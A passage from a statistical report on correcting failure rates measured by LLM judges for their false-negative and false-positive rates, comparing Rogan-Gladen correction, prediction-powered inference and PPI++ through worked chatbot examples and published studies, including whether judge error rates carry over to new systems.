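The corrected rate depends on three estimates: the flagged rate, the FNR and the FPR. An error of one percentage point in the flagged rate changes *x* by 1/J points. The same error in the FNR changes it by *x*/J points, and in the FPR by (1 − *x*)/J points. Squaring these effects, multiplying each by the variance of its estimate and adding the results gives

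Var(*x*) = [*y*(1 − *y*)/*n* + *x*² FNR(1 − FNR)/*f* + (1 − *x*)² FPR(1 − FPR)/*a*] / J²,

where *n* is the number of responses judged, and *f* and *a* are the numbers of failures and acceptable responses that people labelled. For chatbot B, suppose the judge marked 10,000 responses and its error rates come from the original 40 failures and 160 acceptable responses.

| Source | Standard error of the estimate | Effect of a one-point error on *x* | Share of the variance |
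|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged rate, 10,000 responses** | 0.35 points | 1.54 points | 2% |
| **FNR, 40 failures** | 6.8 points | 0.09 points | 3% |
| **FPR, 160 acceptable responses** | 2.4 points | 1.44 points | 94% |

The standard error of the corrected rate is 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0 to 13%. If evaluators treated the error rates as exact, they would report an interval from 5.1% to 7.2%. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) criticised COVID-19 surveys for this mistake.

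At low failure rates, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the judge's false positive rate (FPR), so running the judge on more responses would barely narrow the interval. Labelling 1,600 acceptable responses instead of 160 would narrow it to between 3.5% and 8.8%.

Edwards and colleagues' medical example has the same weakness. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction lowers this to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false-positive rate came from only 32 women without HIV.

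The simple interval also works poorly in small samples, particularly when people find no errors of one kind. If the judge had raised no false alarms on the 160 acceptable responses, the formula would treat an FPR of zero as certain. Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one imaginary error and one imaginary correct verdict to each class, which would make the FPR 1/162. They also add about two flags and two passes to the judge's verdicts and shift the centre of the interval slightly. For chatbot B, the adjusted interval runs from 0 to 12.6%.

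Simulations tested the adjusted interval at 21 levels of accuracy, with 10,000 evaluations at each level. Each evaluation had 1,000 judged responses and 200 labelled ones. The adjusted interval contained the true value about 95% of the time at every level. The interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at the few levels where misses and false alarms nearly cancelled out.

The uncertainty also affects decisions about whether a system is safe enough. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) test whether a failure rate is below a chosen limit, accounting for the same three sources of variance. If the limit is 10%, a chatbot exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of 16.5%. To keep the risk of approving such a chatbot at 5%, evaluators would have to require a flagged rate below 12.8%, so Chatbot B, at 14%, would not pass. If evaluators knew the judge's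 error rates exactly, the cut-off would be 15.9% and Chatbot B would pass.

### Two corrections of published results

The correction makes a clear difference in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). The study compared human and AI reviews of 82 scientific papers to measure how often two reviewers made the same criticism. There were 65,704 pairs of criticisms, so GPT-5.4 judged whether each pair was similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it correctly identified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the dissimilar ones.

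After correction, 20.9% of pairs from two AI reviewers were similar, compared with 3.4% of pairs from two human reviewers. The judge's error rates imply uncorrected figures of about 21% and 6%. The correction hardly changes the AI figure because the judge's misses and false alarms cancel out when about 20% of pairs are similar, but it nearly halves the human figure. Without it, AI reviewers would appear to overlap about three and a half times as much as human reviewers, rather than six times.

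The figure for people depends heavily on the judge's false-positive rate, though. The published percentages imply that the judge wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, so its true false-positive rate could be anywhere from 1% to 9%. At 1%, the overlap between people would be almost 6%, and at 9% it would be negative. The overlap between AI reviewers would be at least 15% in either case. Kim and colleagues included this uncertainty in their intervals. Their finding that AI reviewers repeat one another more than people do holds across that range of error rates, but the factor of six is uncertain.

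Ravikumar tried the correction on the audit of recommended titles and decided against using it for the main results. For films, the correction gave three of the four models negative rates of missing titles. Ravikumar attributes this to the sample, which had only three films missing from the catalogue.

The published figures suggest that the negative results came more directly from a single false alarm. They imply that the judge recognised all three missing films but wrongly flagged one of the 40 real ones, an FPR of 2.5%. It had flagged between 0.6% and 2.7% of the four models' recommendations. Three of those rates were below 2.5%, so the correction made them negative. The correction mainly required hundreds more real films to measure such a low FPR, though more missing films would also have improved the estimate of the FNR.

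The correction was more usable for toys, where many more titles were missing. It changed the range across the four models from 49–61% to 44–65%. The gaps between models widened because dividing by J reverses the shrinkage that the judge's errors cause.

### When human labels alone are better

If people have already labelled a random sample of a chatbot's responses, evaluators can simply report the share that those people marked as failures. For chatbot A, the 200 human labels alone give a failure rate of 20%, with an interval from 14.5% to 25.5%. The Rogan-Gladen interval, based on the same labels and 10,000 judge verdicts, is wider, from 12.8% to 27.2%.

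Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate has the lower variance. The table applies their condition to judges that have equal FNR and FPR and can mark an unlimited number of responses.

| FNR and FPR | Failure rates at which the correction is more precise |
|---|---|
| **15%** | None |
| **10%** | 17% to 83% |
| **5%** | 6% to 94% |
| **1%** | 1% to 99% |

For judges with unequal error rates, the condition is that phi, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, is above 0.71. In the worked example, phi is 0.62. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges met the condition on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

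For chatbot B, which has no human labels of its own, the correction estimates the failure rate only as precisely as people could by labelling about 46 of its responses. Labelling 200 would halve the margin of error.

Evaluators who use the correction can improve it by choosing how many failures and acceptable responses to label. Lee and colleagues suggest a ratio of failures to acceptable responses of about

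*y*/(1 − *y*) × √(FNR/FPR),

with error rates from a pilot of perhaps ten items in each class. For chatbot B, this means 41 failures and 159 acceptable responses, almost the same as the existing validation set. An even split would raise the margin of error from 6.9 points to 8.6. The rule assumes small error rates, and with an FNR of 25% the best split is actually about 17 and 183, but this lowers the margin only to 6.7. People also have to read a response before evaluators know its class, so evaluators can control the split only roughly.

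### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the judge's average verdict on all the responses and adds a correction measured on the labelled ones. In the worked example, the judge flagged 46 of the 200 labelled responses and human raters failed 40, so the judge's rate was three points too high. Subtracting three points from the judge's 23% rate on all the responses gives 20%. Evaluators don't need to estimate the FNR or the FPR, and the method also works for average scores.

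*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains the division of labour: the human labels measure the judge's systematic error, and the extra verdicts reduce the variance. A refinement called PPI++ relies less on a weaker judge. Its estimate is

human failure rate + λ × (judge's rate on unlabelled responses − judge's rate on labelled responses),

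where λ is the value that gives the lowest variance. For a judge that guesses, λ is close to 0 and only the human labels count. In the worked example, it is about 0.58.

| Method for chatbot A | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge alone, uncorrected** | 23% | 22.2% to 23.8% |
| **200 human labels alone** | 20% | 14.5% to 25.5% |
| **Rogan-Gladen** | 20% | 12.8% to 27.2% |
| **PPI** | 20% | 15.0% to 25.0% |
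| **PPI++** | 20% | 15.6% to 24.4% |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in large samples, PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than guessing. It also proves that no comparable method beats PPI++ for yes/no verdicts. Both results assume that the labelled responses are a random sample of those being evaluated.

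Even the best method saves only a modest number of labels. With unlimited judge verdicts, PPI++ makes an estimate from n human labels as precise as one from n/(1 − phi²) human labels alone. In the worked example, 200 labels give the precision of about 320. If the failure rate were 2% and the judge's error rates were unchanged, phi would be 0.29 and 200 labels would give the precision of about 218.

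Chen and colleagues compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen. The 41 to 49 human votes in each sample alone would give a width of about 0.24 to 0.26 under the standard formula. PPI++ therefore avoided the large loss of precision seen with Rogan-Gladen, but these judges seem to have added almost no information to the human votes.

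*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, by Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), gives another method for when labels are few. It finds the failure rate, sensitivity and FPR that together best fit the labelled and unlabelled data, while keeping sensitivity and FPR within ranges estimated from the labels. In the worked example, the FPR would have to be between about 8% and 13%.

These limits reduce variance but can introduce bias if the true rates are outside them. When failures are rare, a wrong limit on the FPR causes the most bias. At a failure rate of 2%, it biases the result 49 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity. In tests on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods. Grouping responses by the judge's confidence and applying the method separately to each group gave reductions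 of up to about 30%.

### What has to stay the same in a new system

Every correction assumes that something measured on the labelled responses also holds for the responses being evaluated. These assumptions are all reasonable when the labelled responses are a random sample of the same chatbot's responses. They conflict when evaluators use labels on chatbot A's responses to correct the result for chatbot B.

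| Method | What must be the same for A and B | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| **PPI with A's labels** | The gap between the judge's rate and people's | 11% |
| **Correcting each verdict by its reliability on A** | The share of flagged and of unflagged responses that are failures | 14.7% |
| **Rogan-Gladen with A's labels** | The FNR and the FPR | 6.2% |

The first two quantities change with prevalence even if the judge treats failures and acceptable responses as before. Lee and colleagues therefore prefer Rogan-Gladen when the failure rate may have changed. In their simulations, it stays unbiased in that case while the others do not, but the simulations hold the judge's FNR and FPR fixed.

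Fixed error rates would be especially convenient for comparing systems, because the FPR cancels out. The difference between chatbots A and B is 9/0.65, or 13.8 points, with an interval from about 10 to 17, much narrower than the interval for either chatbot's failure rate.

But dividing by J also magnifies any change in the error rates. If the judge's FPR on chatbot B were really 5% instead of 10%, chatbot B's failure rate would be 12.9% instead of 6.2%, and the gap between the chatbots would be about 7 points, well outside that interval.

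In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found such errors when comparing the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions from multiple subjects. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| **True difference** | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| **Uncorrected** | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
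| **Rogan-Gladen, shared labels** | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| **Rogan-Gladen, separate labels for each model** | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| **PPI++, separate labels for each model** | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

In biology, the judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Sharing the labels made Gemma appear far behind, with apparent certainty, when it was slightly ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but its interval narrowly missed the true difference.

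Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two values, with intervals. This would have given a clear warning in biology, but not in maths, where the interval for the difference in J included zero and the shared correction still made the result worse. Sharing labels also biases PPI++ when the models' accuracy differs, unless λ equals 1/J, which turns it into Rogan-Gladen.

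### Testing whether error rates carry over

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested the assumption on 35 versions of a coding agent, an AI system that tries to fix real software bugs. Three language models judged the agents' fixes for 250 bugs without running the code, and the software's own tests supplied the reference labels. Li counts a successful fix as the positive, so the paper's false-positive rate, the share of failed fixes that the judge accepts, is the FNR in this report.

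| Judge | Median FNR | Range over the 35 agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash** | 65.7% | 7.5% to 95.0% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 66.0% | 9.5% to 90.0% |
| **GPT-6 Sol** | 40.0% | 2.0% to 69.0% |

Some of this variation could arise because agents fail on different bugs, so Li also compared failed fixes for the same bug. The judges were more likely to accept a failed fix from a better agent. The rank correlation between an agent's success rate and how readily the judges accepted its failed fixes averaged 0.82. A later check on eight versions of another agent gave 0.94, though it used the same set of bugs. The reason may be that better agents make subtler mistakes. If so, a judge's FNR will tend to rise as the systems it evaluates improve.

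Li then compared 20 pairs of related versions, most of them upgrades. The judges' uncorrected estimates of the change in success rate were off by 3.8 points on average. Correcting the new version's result with error rates measured on the old one raised the average error to 19.5 points. These judges were weak, with a J of roughly 0.2 to 0.4, so the correction magnified every change in their error rates by a factor of about 2.5 to 5. The size of the increase in average error is uncertain because, in about a quarter of the bootstrap samples, the old version's J was zero or negative for at least one pair.

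The correction did less harm on 1,106 expert-labelled attempts at web tasks, where it raised the average error from 4.3 points to 6.7. In simulations where the judges' error rates were the same for every agent, the correction on average left the error unchanged or reduced it. The harm therefore came from differences in error rates between agents, rather than from noise alone.

Many teams recheck a judge on a fixed set of old, labelled outputs. This can show that the judge has changed, but not that it makes different errors on a new system's outputs. People need to label some of the new outputs to detect those errors. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes testing whether the corrected scores match the human labels on average for each new system. If they don't, evaluators should recalibrate the judge or make no claim about how well the system performs.

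A small check can miss a serious change. People checking 50 responses from chatbot B would find, on average, about three failures if its true failure rate were 6.2% and about six if it were 12.9%. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Once people have labelled enough new outputs for a reliable check, adding the judge's verdicts makes the result only a little more precise. Li simulated labelling 80 tasks for both versions in each pair and adding the judge's verdicts with PPI++. The intervals were only 5% narrower than with human labels alone for the coding agents, and 13% narrower for the web agents.
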